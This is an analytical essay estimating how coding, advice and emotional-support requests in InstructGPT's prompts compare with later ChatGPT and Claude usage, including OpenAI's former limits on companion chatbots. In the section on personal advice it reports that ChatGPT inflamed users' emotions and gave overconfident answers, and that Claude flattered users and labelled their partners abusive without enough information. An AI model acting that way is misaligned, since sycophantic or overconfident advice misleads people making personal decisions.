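| Mid-2025 | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Technical Help messages, in the 2025 study | About 5% |
| July 2024 | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Technical Help messages, in Signals | 13.5% |
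| September 2026 | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Technical Help messages, in Signals | 4.6% |
| Early 2025 | Claude | Conversations matched to computer and mathematical occupations, out of those that might involve an occupational task | 37% |
| September 2025 report | Claude.ai | Conversations about coding | 36% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude chat and Cowork | Conversations whose main output was code or technical work | About 17% |

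### Why Claude's share is so much higher

Chatterji and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap between ChatGPT's 4.2% and Claude's 33% or 37%. They believe that Claude has different kinds of users, and they point out that Anthropic's sample included only conversations that might involve an occupational task. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its figures are the better guide to how people use chatbots, but both reasons are sensible and can be tested, at least roughly.

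The restriction to occupational tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap between coding's 37% share of the restricted Claude sample and its 4.2% share on ChatGPT. If coding were also 4.2% of all Claude conversations, Anthropic would have had to exclude nearly nine out of ten conversations, none of them about code, to reach 37%. In 2026, less than half of chat and Cowork conversations were personal, even at weekends. Even if Anthropic had excluded half of all conversations in early 2025, coding would still have been about 18% of the total, more than four times its share on ChatGPT.

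The whole Technical Help category, including mathematics, made up 18% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. Claude's 37% is two to almost four times as high. Comparing samples that both contain mostly work therefore removes a substantial part of the gap, but a large difference remains.

The difference in users better explains the remaining gap. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of employment in the United States, but roughly 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey. The survey overstates the contrast somewhat, because Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, and programmers may be more willing than others to answer questions about AI. Still, ChatGPT's users could not plausibly have the same makeup, because 30% of its weekly users in July 2025 would have been about 210 million people, far more than the number of programmers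 in the world.

However, people's occupations don't determine what they ask for. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other things. These may well include coding.

The same person may also use the two chatbots for different purposes. A programmer who asks Claude about bugs and ChatGPT about dinner would raise Claude's coding share and lower ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues' explanation is correct but incomplete because it doesn't consider this. Neither company publishes data that links a person's use of both products, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from who the users are and how much from which chatbot they choose for each task.

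### How far short InstructGPT's prompts fell

Without a figure for code in the InstructGPT data, any ratio has to start from a guess. This table shows how many times more common coding was later, for three possible shares of InstructGPT's prompts:

| Assumed share of InstructGPT prompts | ChatGPT, 2025 study (4.2%) | ChatGPT, September 2026 (estimated 2.5%) | Claude.ai, September 2025 report (36%) |
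|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 times | 5 times | 72 times |
| 1% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 36 times |
| 2% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 18 times |

Coding's share of prompts was probably two to eight times as large in consumer ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025 as in InstructGPT's data. The gap has since shrunk because programming became a smaller part of what people send to ChatGPT. It was never large in percentage points. Matching the mix in the 2025 study would have required replacing only about three or four of every hundred InstructGPT prompts with requests about code.

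If the guesses are reasonable, coding's share was at least 18 times as large for Claude as for InstructGPT. Using the 2026 share of conversations that produced code would lower this ratio to about eight, but that count leaves out requests to explain code.

The comparison with all traffic, including company accounts, the API and agents, is the one that matters most for judging how people now use language models to write software. It's also impossible to calculate from published data. The overall share would be

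share of coding in all traffic = Σ w_k × s_k

where w_k is the fraction of traffic that goes through product k and s_k is coding's share within that product. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some values of s_k, in different units, but they don't publish a matching set of weights.

Coding's overall share depends heavily on how much of the traffic comes from agents. If coding made up 3% of chat and 80% of agent use, its overall share would be about 7% with agents at 5% of traffic, and about 42% with agents at half.

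OpenAI hasn't published enough about its agents to settle which is closer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for multi-step tasks, together passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026. That is about 1% of the billion weekly users OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT the following month. But an agent can work for a long time on one instruction, so those users could account for few of the messages but a large part of the tokens.

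Not all Codex use should be counted as coding, either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that developers adopted Codex first, but that the number of non-developers using it has since grown faster. Among individual users, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. That growth may have started from a small number, so it doesn't show what fraction of Codex's work is still programming.

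## Advice

Labelers marked 3.9% of the prompts in InstructGPT's test set as requesting advice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports this figure in an appendix, not in its table of ten use-case categories. Later figures for advice on ChatGPT and Claude range from about 6% to 29%, mostly because the definitions of advice differ. Under the definitions closest to the labelers', advice is two to four times as common in the later data as in InstructGPT's test set.

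### What the labelers flagged

The test set had 3,196 prompts, so 3.9% is about 125 of them if labelers checked every one. The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. Labelers also flagged 11.2% of the test prompts (about 358) as requesting opinionated content and 0.8% (about 26) as requesting moral judgment. Brainstorming's share in the table of categories is also 11.2%, but by coincidence, since the two percentages come from different sets of prompts.

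Each prompt got exactly one of the ten categories but could get several flags or none. No combination of the categories would give the share of advice, because the researchers filed requests for advice under different categories. They put a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career under brainstorming, because the answer is a list. They put under chat a question to an enlightened Buddha about how to find greater peace, because the prompt is a script. One of their GPT-3 examples, which supplies an article on yoga mats and asks what to consider when buying one, went under closed QA.

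The three flags can't be added together either, because they overlap. A question about whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative could get all three. Between 11.2% and 15.9% of the test prompts had at least one flag.

Ouyang and colleagues don't define "requests advice", but their instructions for the final evaluations give a hint. Labelers could usually prefer a much more helpful answer even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes domains such as therapy and medical or legal advice. They also checked whether the model's answers gave harmful advice. So labelers presumably thought of advice as something a person might act on and regret. They would surely have labeled a question about chest pain as a request for advice, but not the paper's example about the derivative of the sine function.

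"Opinionated content" is harder to interpret. It could mean questions like "Who was the best human who ever lived?", another of the GPT-3 examples, or requests for persuasive essays. If it includes essays, the 11.2% partly measures writing. None of the later studies has a matching figure, and the nearest is for politics, government and law, which came up in 7.8% of the ChatGPT conversations in Rutgers University's American panel. Of those conversations, 43% concerned society at large, or about 3.4% of the total, but many of them may have asked only for facts.

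### From test prompts to training prompts

Labelers flagged advice only in the test set, which the model never trained on. We therefore have to infer the share of advice in the training prompts from other features that labelers flagged in both sets.

Opinionated content made up 11.2% of the test prompts but 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts. If advice was rarer in training by the same proportion, it made up about 2.7% of the training prompts. Requests for moral judgment were more common in training (1.1%) than in the test set (0.8%), but the test set had only 26 such requests, so the difference could easily be chance.

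The sets also differ in how many of their tasks were closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt. These made up 11.8% of the test prompts and 19.4% of the training prompts. People asking for advice seldom supply all the information they need (the yoga-mat example is an exception), so more closed-domain tasks leave less room for advice. If its share of the remaining prompts was the same in both sets, its share in training was

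3.9% × (1 − 0.194) ÷ (1 − 0.118) ≈ 3.6%

A range of 2.7% to 3.9% therefore seems reasonable. The PPO step used 31,144 customer prompts, so roughly 840 to 1,210 of them would be requests for advice, counting all subjects, including careers and skin conditions.

### Help with personal decisions

The narrowest of the later definitions covers only guidance about a person's own life. Anthropic published a study of such requests to Claude in April 2026. According to *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic started with a million conversations, and about 6% of those that remained after filtering sought personal guidance. *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*, from the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, gives the 6% as a share of the whole million. If the filter removed many conversations,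 the number seeking guidance could differ noticeably between the two accounts.

Ámbito also gives the subjects of these requests. The last column multiplies each share by 6%:

| Subject | Share of personal guidance | Share of Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellbeing | 27% | 1.6% |
| Work and career | 26% | 1.6% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Finance | 11% | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 24% | 1.4% |

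The career question in the InstructGPT paper would fit here, where work is nearly as common a subject as health and more than twice as common as relationships.

A much higher figure for ChatGPT comes from an internal OpenAI document. An employee gave it to the New York Times, where Kashmir Hill reported on it on 29 November 2026. According to Clubic, the document puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of them about difficulties with other people. Relationship advice would then make up about 7% of ChatGPT conversations, ten times its share on Claude.

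It would be a mistake to put all of that down to the users.

OpenAI has not published the document, so its definition of life advice, its sample and its dates are unknown. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) adds that the figures don't show how many different people ask for such advice, or how often.

The 15% is also higher than OpenAI's earlier data would suggest. In the 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection. Their examples for that category include a user whose wife is angry with him and another who is happy about a promotion, so requests for relationship advice alone must have been even rarer.

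Part of the difference may be real growth, because the study's data ended in June 2025. Different definitions could account for much of the rest. A request for a reply to an angry sister would probably have counted as personal writing in the study, but may well count as life advice in the internal document.

Researchers at both companies found fault with their models' advice. Infobae reports that OpenAI's model behaviour team found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a partner will love the user again, and tended to start its analysis before it had enough context. Ámbito reports that Anthropic found Claude too ready to agree with the user in about one in four relationship conversations. In an earlier study, Anthropic had found that Claude called users' partners narcissistic or abusive without enough information. These findings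 are fairly credible, since neither company had an interest in exaggerating them. They also show that the quality of advice, unlike that of a factual answer, depends on circumstances the user may not have mentioned.

### Health

About 6% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. That category is broader than medicine, and its examples include questions about eyebrows and oily skin. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports a separate figure that OpenAI later gave Axios. That figure evidently includes some requests that the study's category might not, such as explaining medical bills and comparing insurance plans. The two figures are close, but because they may cover different requests, they support each other less than they seem to.

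Health was the main topic of 10.2% of the Rutgers panel's conversations. People asked a question in four in five of these, or about 8% of all the panel's conversations. They asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6% of the health conversations. Some people wanted help for somebody else. Among parents, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did.

It is hard to tell how many health questions are requests for advice. OpenAI's instructions to its classifier use "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message unrelated to work. Taken literally, it is a factual question, but most people who type it probably have a pimple and are wondering whether to put ice on it.

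The Rutgers data also includes advice that OpenAI's scheme would spread across several categories, since none of the 24 ChatGPT categories is for law, money or careers. In the Rutgers panel, 53% of political conversations, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. OpenAI's classifier might put a question about an eviction notice under how-to advice or specific information, depending on the wording.

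### Claude's guidance label

Guidance was the main output of 11% of the chat and Cowork conversations in Anthropic's June 2026 report, and more than 80% of those conversations were personal. In the same report, "recommendations" accounted for 22% of personal conversations.

Guidance and recommendations look like two names for one label. If at least 80% of guidance was personal, then personal guidance made up at least 8.8% of all conversations. The weekday and weekend shares of personal use average about 39% over a week. So guidance must have been the main output of about

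8.8% ÷ 39% ≈ 22%

of personal conversations. That matches the figure for recommendations, and a separate label of that size would have appeared in Anthropic's ranking next to it. Adding the two figures together would therefore count the same conversations twice.

By this measure, personal guidance makes up about 9% of all conversations, 1.5 times the 6% in Anthropic's April study, though both figures come from the same company in the same year. The output label is probably broader and may include suggestions for what to watch in the evening, which would hardly count as a personal decision. InstructGPT's labelers faced a similar choice with the request for ten science fiction books, and nobody outside the project knows whether they would have called it advice.

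Anthropic also estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt. The estimate was under ten years for prompts that led to guidance and over sixteen for those that led to academic papers, so people evidently ask for guidance in plain language. Requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m., and medical questions and requests for investment advice become more common at weekends.

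### Practical Guidance

OpenAI's broadest category of advice, Practical Guidance, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of all messages, how-to advice for 8.5%, health and self-care for about 6%, and creative ideation for about 4%.

Chatterji and colleagues distinguish Practical Guidance from Seeking Information by whether the answer depends on the user. A question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is Seeking Information because the times are the same for everyone, while a request for a training plan that suits the runner's goals and fitness is Practical Guidance. The distinction is sensible, but the examples in the classifier's instructions don't follow it closely. They label "How do I turn off my screensaver?" as Practical Guidance, although the answer needn't change much from person to person.

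Practical Guidance has been the largest topic on ChatGPT in every month since March 2025, according to Rijo. Its share has changed little, from 26.1% in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, and the rise may come mostly from the growth of personal use. In mid-2025, Practical Guidance made up 24% of work messages, which implies about 31% of personal ones. If those rates stayed constant, the 19-point fall in the share of work messages would account for about 1.3 points of the 2.0-point rise.

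The same study also sorted messages by O*NET work activity. "Providing consultation and advice" accounted for 9.2% of all messages but only 3.1% of work messages. Since about a third of the sample was for work, the share among personal messages must have been about 12%.

In O*NET, this activity means giving advice to other people, as a consultant does. OpenAI told its classifier to pick the activity the user was trying to carry out, so a person asking about a rash should not count. But the classifier seems to have counted mostly people who wanted advice. If it had counted only people who give advice, the share should have been higher at work, where consultants and lawyers do so for a living, but it was lower. This makes the 9.2% more relevant here than the activity's name implies, although the O*NET labels are not very reliable.

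### Is a how-to question a request for advice?

Practical Guidance (29%) and the labelers' 3.9% cover different things, because Practical Guidance includes tutoring and how-to questions, which ask for information. Dividing 29% by 3.9% therefore doesn't show that advice was underrepresented more than sevenfold in InstructGPT's prompts.

The objection is right about tutoring. One of OpenAI's tutoring examples asks for an explanation of derivatives and integrals, and one of InstructGPT's open QA examples asks how to take a derivative. A labeler would have had no reason to flag either as a request for advice. Much of creative ideation should not count as advice either, since a list of names for a coffee shop is closer to a piece of writing. The boundary is odd in places. For example, OpenAI puts ideas for an anniversary present under creative ideation, but "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?"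 under relationships.

How-to questions are more mixed. The screensaver question has one correct answer for a given computer, but "My car won't start; what should I try?" requires judging what is likely to be wrong and what to check first, and bad advice could be expensive. OpenAI doesn't publish the proportions of these two kinds of question, so it is safest to calculate the total both with and without how-to advice.

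The estimate for ChatGPT removes tutoring and ideation from Practical Guidance but doesn't add advice from other categories, such as laptop recommendations or suggestions for improving a speech. This makes it somewhat conservative. However, the classifier has a known bias towards Practical Guidance, so some of the remaining messages probably belong under Seeking Information.

### How far advice was underrepresented

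Here are the main candidates for comparison, from the narrowest definition to the widest:

| Later figure | Unit | Share | Multiple of 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal guidance, April 2026 study | Conversations | About 6% | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT, health and relationships, 2025 study | Messages | 7.9% | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT, consultation and advice, 2025 study | Messages | 9.2% | 2.4 |
| Claude, guidance as main output, June 2026 report | Conversations | 11% | 2.8 |
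| ChatGPT, life advice, internal document | Conversations | About 15% | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT, health, relationships and how-to advice, 2025 study | Messages | 16.4% | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT, Practical Guidance, September 2026 | Messages | 28.1% | 7.2 |

The 11% figure for Claude is the best single match for the labelers' flag. It covers guidance on any subject, and Anthropic labels explanations and educational materials separately, so it already excludes most of what the objection would remove. Its weakness is that Claude and ChatGPT have different users. For ChatGPT, counting health, relationships and half of how-to advice gives about 12%. Both figures suggest that advice was about three times as common in the later prompts as in InstructGPT's test prompts.

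A range of two to four times is defensible. The multiple is two if labelers would have flagged no how-to questions and four if they would have flagged all of them. If advice really made up 2.7% of the training prompts, the same assumptions give three to six times. Either way, the shortfall in percentage points was larger than the one for coding on ChatGPT. To match a share of 11% or 12%, OpenAI would have had to replace seven or eight of every hundred test prompts with requests for advice.

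The gap almost disappears when InstructGPT's customers are compared with people at work. Consultation and advice made up 3.1% of ChatGPT's work messages, slightly less than the labelers' 3.9%. On Claude, less than a fifth of guidance came from conversations that were not personal, so guidance was the main output of at most about 3.6% of those conversations. The two measures agree well, though neither was designed for this comparison. InstructGPT's customers, most of them developers testing a product, seem to have asked for advice about as often as people now do at work. The requests missing from their prompts were mostly about people's own lives.

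## Emotional support and companionship

Conversations about feelings and relationships, or for support or company, make up roughly 2% to 3% of use on both ChatGPT and Claude. Their share of InstructGPT's prompts is unknown because OpenAI had no label for them. Based on the labels it did use, the share could be anywhere from almost none to several percent.

### What the InstructGPT data reveal

Of the ten categories, chat is the closest to emotional support, at 8.4%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes three chat prompts for InstructGPT. Only the question to an enlightened Buddha concerns the writer's state of mind, and a developer building a meditation app could just as easily have written it.

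The examples for the older GPT-3 come closer to emotional support. In one, a person tells a friendly AI assistant, "I'm feeling kind of down today." In another, a man who hasn't left his home in two weeks turns down a friend's invitation to see a movie. The researchers invented both, but presumably based them on real prompts. But the message about feeling down follows exactly the same opening lines as the InstructGPT example about cancelling a subscription, so those lines look like a template that customers reused. A customer who added a sad message to the template may have been sad, or may have been testing how the model handled sadness.

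Chat made up 8.4% of InstructGPT prompts. If every emotional prompt counted as chat, about 23% of chat prompts would have to be emotional to match the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI later classified as relationships and personal reflection. That seems high, but the data doesn't rule it out. The emotional share could even exceed 8.4%, because some emotional prompts probably ended up in other categories. For example, the request for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career is under brainstorming.

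Labelers also marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, but this figure doesn't measure emotional use. When the researchers screened labelers, they treated text as sensitive if it could arouse strong negative feelings in a reader, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent or political, regardless of what the writer felt. A widower's message about missing his wife might not meet that criterion, though a racist joke would.

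Customers' prompts were flagged for sensitive content more often than labelers' prompts. In the training data for the first step, most of which labelers wrote, 0.9% of prompts were flagged. If the labelers' prompts in the reward model's data had the same rate, the rate for customers' prompts was about 8%. So customers wrote many sensitive prompts that labelers didn't think of or didn't care to write.

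Labelers recorded whether each answer in the evaluations encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Ouyang and colleagues found such answers too rare to compare the models. This may mean that few test prompts raised self-harm, but the evidence is weak because the models may have handled some of those prompts well.

OpenAI's filters probably removed a larger share of emotional prompts than of most other kinds. Deduplication might have reduced a long emotional conversation to one or two prompts. People who write about their own lives also tend to mention names and places, which OpenAI filtered out of the training data.

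### What OpenAI let developers build

Companionship was also scarce among approved applications because OpenAI's API rules discouraged it. OpenAI approved or rejected applications case by case, according to *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021).

Parts of OpenAI's guidelines survive in discussions on its developer forum. In *Safety guidance*, a developer quotes the section on companionship bots. OpenAI did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual chatbots. General friendship bots faced a "very high bar", and OpenAI only occasionally approved chatbots for any kind of social conversation, with strict limits on topics. Another developer, who was building an open-ended chatbot called Raven, understood that mental health topics, including loneliness, depression and anxiety, were also off limits. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff calls open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case".

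The developers in that discussion concluded from the guidelines that OpenAI had set a very high bar for such chatbots but hadn't banned them. A short answer elsewhere on the forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, is stricter and rejects open-ended conversational AI because of the risks of misuse, straying into medical or legal advice, and "people becoming attached".

OpenAI also warned in its documentation, quoted in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, that a model could distress someone by damaging their self-esteem or encouraging gambling, drug use or self-harm. One developer replied that these reasons don't explain the ban on romantic conversation, which he thought OpenAI had adopted to avoid bad publicity. He had a point, though a company worried about users becoming attached would have reason to ban romantic bots first. He also complained that a rule change had blocked his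 application halfway through development. If developers couldn't count on approval even after months of work, some who wanted to make a companion surely chose another project or another model.

There were exceptions, according to two users in the forum discussion *using GPT-3?*. One reports that Replika, a companion app, had partnered with OpenAI in September 2020, and that its founder spoke of using GPT-3 for one in five responses. The other says OpenAI approved his friendship bot after he wrote fixed responses for certain topics.

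### Project December

The best-documented case of enforcement involved Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer made with GPT-3 in September 2020. Its main character was Samantha, a warm and curious chatbot named after the AI in the film *Her*. Visitors could also create their own characters from a short description and a sample of the character's speech.

Joshua Barbeau, a writer and actor, used the site to imitate his fiancée Jessica, who had died eight years earlier. He talked to the imitation for several months and felt it eased his grief. The San Francisco Chronicle published his story on 23 July 2021, and Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reproduces the article with notes. After the Chronicle article appeared, Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota so that more people could use the site.

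Instead, OpenAI told him that Project December broke its guidelines. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI's email acknowledged that some users had had good experiences but said Rohrer would have to stop users from creating their own characters, filter sensitive topics and monitor conversations for toxic language. He refused, and argued in an interview with The Register that talking to a chatbot is "the most private conversation you can have" (quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, 2021). OpenAI withdrew his access to GPT-3 that September. Samantha ran briefly on weaker models before Rohrer shut it down.

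People evidently wanted this kind of conversation in 2021, and GPT-3 was good enough to provide it. But Barbeau's messages could not have reached InstructGPT's training data because he sent them through a finished application.

### What the rules left open in the Playground

OpenAI's pre-launch review applied to products. OpenAI asked developers for a video of the application in use, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and the approval it gave was "for production". Raven's developer, who didn't expect approval any time soon, planned to keep talking to his chatbot privately as research. Nothing in the published rules suggests that customers needed approval to write about their own loneliness in the Playground.

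When OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021, it prohibited all users from knowingly generating sexual content or anything that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Those rules would have affected some intimate conversations, but not conversations about ordinary sadness.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. One example it gives is role play of racist fantasies, which was more common than the company had expected.

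Price and limited memory probably discouraged people from using the Playground for companionship more than the rules did. The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, so it lost the beginning of a long conversation. The pre-launch form lists the largest GPT-3 model at about $60 per million tokens. Because the customer had to resend the conversation so far with every message, each message could cost up to 12 cents at that price, and a hundred messages could cost $12.

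OpenAI relaxed its review on 25 October 2022, when it stopped making developers wait for approval, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. Five weeks later it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had been reluctant to let developers build. It kept some of the old restrictions for other people's products. When it later opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, its policy prohibited any "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", as The Decoder reported, but several "girlfriend" bots appeared within days.

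### Later figures

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% as games and role play. The second category might include conversations with an invented partner, but also trivia games.

In June 2025, Anthropic published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*. The study started with about 4.5 million Claude conversations, excluded those in which people wanted stories or other content, and used Claude to identify the ones that met an emotional or psychological need. These came to 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the initial set. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

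Anthropic's definition includes coaching and advice about other people, so much of the 2.9% overlaps with the personal guidance in the previous section.

| Product and period | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | Games and role play | Messages | 0.4% |
| Claude, 2025 study | Any emotional or psychological need, including coaching | Conversations | 2.9% |
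| Claude, 2025 study | Companionship and role play | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| ChatGPT, US panel, July 2025 to June 2026 | Emotional support, even as a minor part | Conversations | About 4% |

The last row comes from Rutgers University's panel of Americans who shared their ChatGPT conversations. Its figure is higher at least partly because Rutgers used a classifier to detect emotional support anywhere in a conversation, while Chatterji and colleagues gave each message a single category. A request for help with a resignation letter that mentions crying at work would count toward the panel's figure, but probably not toward the 1.9%.

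The 1.9% figure is probably somewhat low, because the study left out deleted conversations and its sampling gave long ones too little weight. If conversations about relationships and feelings are twice as long as average, the true share of messages is about 3.7%.

### A small share of a large number

A share of 1.9% sounds negligible, but people sent ChatGPT an average of 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025:

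2,627 million × 0.019 ≈ 50 million messages a day

People sent ChatGPT nearly 580 messages a second about relationships and personal reflection. At that rate, 46 seconds of these messages would equal the number of customer prompts, on all subjects, in the training set for InstructGPT's reward model. If these topics' share of messages is really 3.7%, the daily number is close to 100 million.

The calculation is approximate because it applies an average for the whole study period to the traffic at its end. A year earlier, people sent 451 million messages a day. If the share was also 1.9% then, messages about relationships and personal reflection grew from about 9 million to 50 million a day even though their share stayed the same.

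The number of people involved is harder to estimate. Fifty million messages could come from 10 million people who each send five or from half a million who each send a hundred, and the difference matters to anyone worried about dependence.

### Heavy users

The main evidence on how emotional use varies among users comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional involvement, such as a user confiding in the model or calling it a friend. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users.

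Most conversations contained few such signs, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. The researchers compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice mode users, so their data can't provide an overall share to compare with the 1.9%.

In the second part of the study, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT most tended to report more loneliness and dependence on it. The researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so this doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

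People used a much smaller product in a similar way. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes a chatbot that Luke Whiting and a friend built for entertainment. It received thousands of messages, some from people who were close to homelessness or having thoughts of self-harm, and a few users talked to it incessantly. The founders eventually shut it down. They hadn't offered emotional support, so a product's stated purpose is a poor guide to what people will use it for.

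If emotional use was as concentrated in the Playground, the cap on prompts per customer would have left even less of it in the dataset. Suppose 20 of the roughly 5,500 customers had each sent 2,000 emotional prompts. OpenAI would have kept at most 200 from each, or 4,000 of the 40,000, even before deduplication.

### Why therapy can top a ranking

Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranks uses of generative AI for Harvard Business Review, put therapy and companionship first in 2025. His ranking seems to contradict a share of 2% or 3%, and newspapers have often quoted it as though most people used chatbots this way.

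According to Chatterji and colleagues, he compiled the ranking by collecting and labelling posts on Reddit and Quora, along with online articles. They think his sample was probably unrepresentative. OpenAI has an obvious interest in emotional use looking rare, but the criticism is correct regardless of who makes it. The number of posts about a use depends on two things:

posts about a use = people with that use × chance that each of them posts about it

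Suppose 20% of people use a chatbot to edit emails and one in 2,000 of them writes about it online, while 2% use it as a therapist and one in 100 of them writes about it. Among a million people, that gives 100 posts about emails and 200 about therapy, even though therapy is a tenth as common. We can't correct for this using the posts alone, because they don't show how many people used a chatbot without writing about it.

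The gap in this example is invented but plausible. Someone who feels that a chatbot got them through a divorce may well want to tell strangers about it, while hardly anyone does so because a chatbot shortened an email.

Zao-Sanders's ranking also covers generative AI as a whole, including apps such as Replika that people download specifically for company. The ChatGPT and Claude figures exclude those apps, so they probably understate companionship's share of all chatbot use. The ranking is better read as evidence that people value this use, or at least find it worth discussing, than as an estimate of how common it is.

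### Expressing

OpenAI's intent labels seem to offer a more direct measure. Messages labeled Expressing averaged 11% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, rising from just under 8% in July 2024 to about 13.8% in late June 2025. The June 2025 figure is the share left after subtracting Asking and Doing.

On its Signals page, OpenAI describes Expressing messages as those in which a user expresses "views or feelings" without wanting information or action. But the classifier's instructions don't mention feelings and define Expressing only by what it isn't, so the definition also fits messages that aren't emotional use, such as "Thanks, that worked", "good morning" and "haha".

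Such messages could account for much of the 11%. If conversations averaged four user messages and one in four ended with a thank-you, about 6% of all messages would be thank-yous.

Work messages are a better check on whether emotional use explains most Expressing messages. About 9% of work messages were Expressing, although few people discuss their feelings while drafting a report. Since roughly a third of the sample was for work, the figure for personal messages must have been about 12%. The gap should be much larger than three points if most Expressing messages came from emotional use.

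Expressing made up 11% of messages, while Self-Expression, the topic that contains relationships, games and small talk, made up a little over 4%. More than half of the Expressing messages must therefore have come from other topics, where people were presumably reacting to an answer about something else.

The Expressing category also excludes a good deal of emotional use. The message "I can't stop thinking about my ex, what should I do?" counts as Asking, and a request for help with a letter to a dead parent counts as Doing.

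The growth of personal use explains little of the increase. Expressing makes up 9% of work messages and 12% of personal messages. At those rates, the fall in work's share from 47% to 27% would have raised Expressing by only 0.6 percentage points, but it rose by about six. Most of the increase must come from Expressing becoming more common in work messages, personal messages or both. People may be confiding in ChatGPT more, or they may just be greeting it, joking with it and thanking it more.

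Signals has a similar problem with its topics. The combined share of Self-Expression and Other/Unknown more than doubled between July 2024 and September 2026, but it also includes questions about the model itself and messages the classifier couldn't place. The monthly share of the relationships category would be far more informative. OpenAI's classifier already separates that category from greetings, so OpenAI could publish its share without reading any more messages.

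## Why the mix changed: the product, the users or their habits

InstructGPT's prompts were more often requests for new text, and less often questions or requests for advice, than ChatGPT's messages are. One possible reason is the product, because people may ask for different things in a chat window with search and image tools than on a test page. Another is that the users, once mostly developers, are now the general public. A third is that people's habits changed as they got used to chatbots. Since mid-2024, most of the shift towards personal use seems to have come from existing users. It is harder to tell whether new habits or a better product caused that change. More than half of the shift from requesting output to asking questions happened before the data begins.

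### What the chat window changed

About 5,100 of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, or 15.5%, were the beginning of a text that the customer wanted continued. ChatGPT's users have little reason to write this way, so the change of product probably removed most such prompts.

That would have lowered generation's share, but not by enough. Even if every continuation-style prompt counted as generation, leaving them all out would give generation a share of

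(45.6 − 15.5) ÷ (100 − 15.5) ≈ 35.6%

The estimate for ChatGPT is 20% to 25%. The disappearance of continuation prompts therefore explains at most 10 points of the 20-to-25-point fall. It probably explains less, because someone who once typed the first line of a frog story may now ask for one.

A chat window also makes it easy to ask follow-up questions and request revisions. ChatGPT gave everyone access to the kind of open-ended conversation that OpenAI's API rules had discouraged.

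Later tools added new uses, most visibly images. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The product is the obvious cause of this change. The effect of web search is harder to isolate because, as Search Engine Journal points out, Signals doesn't show how often ChatGPT consulted websites.

### From work to personal use

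Chatterji and colleagues estimated how many messages a day people sent for work and for other purposes:

| Daily messages | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Non-work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Work messages more than tripled, so people clearly didn't give up using ChatGPT for work. They just added personal messages much faster.

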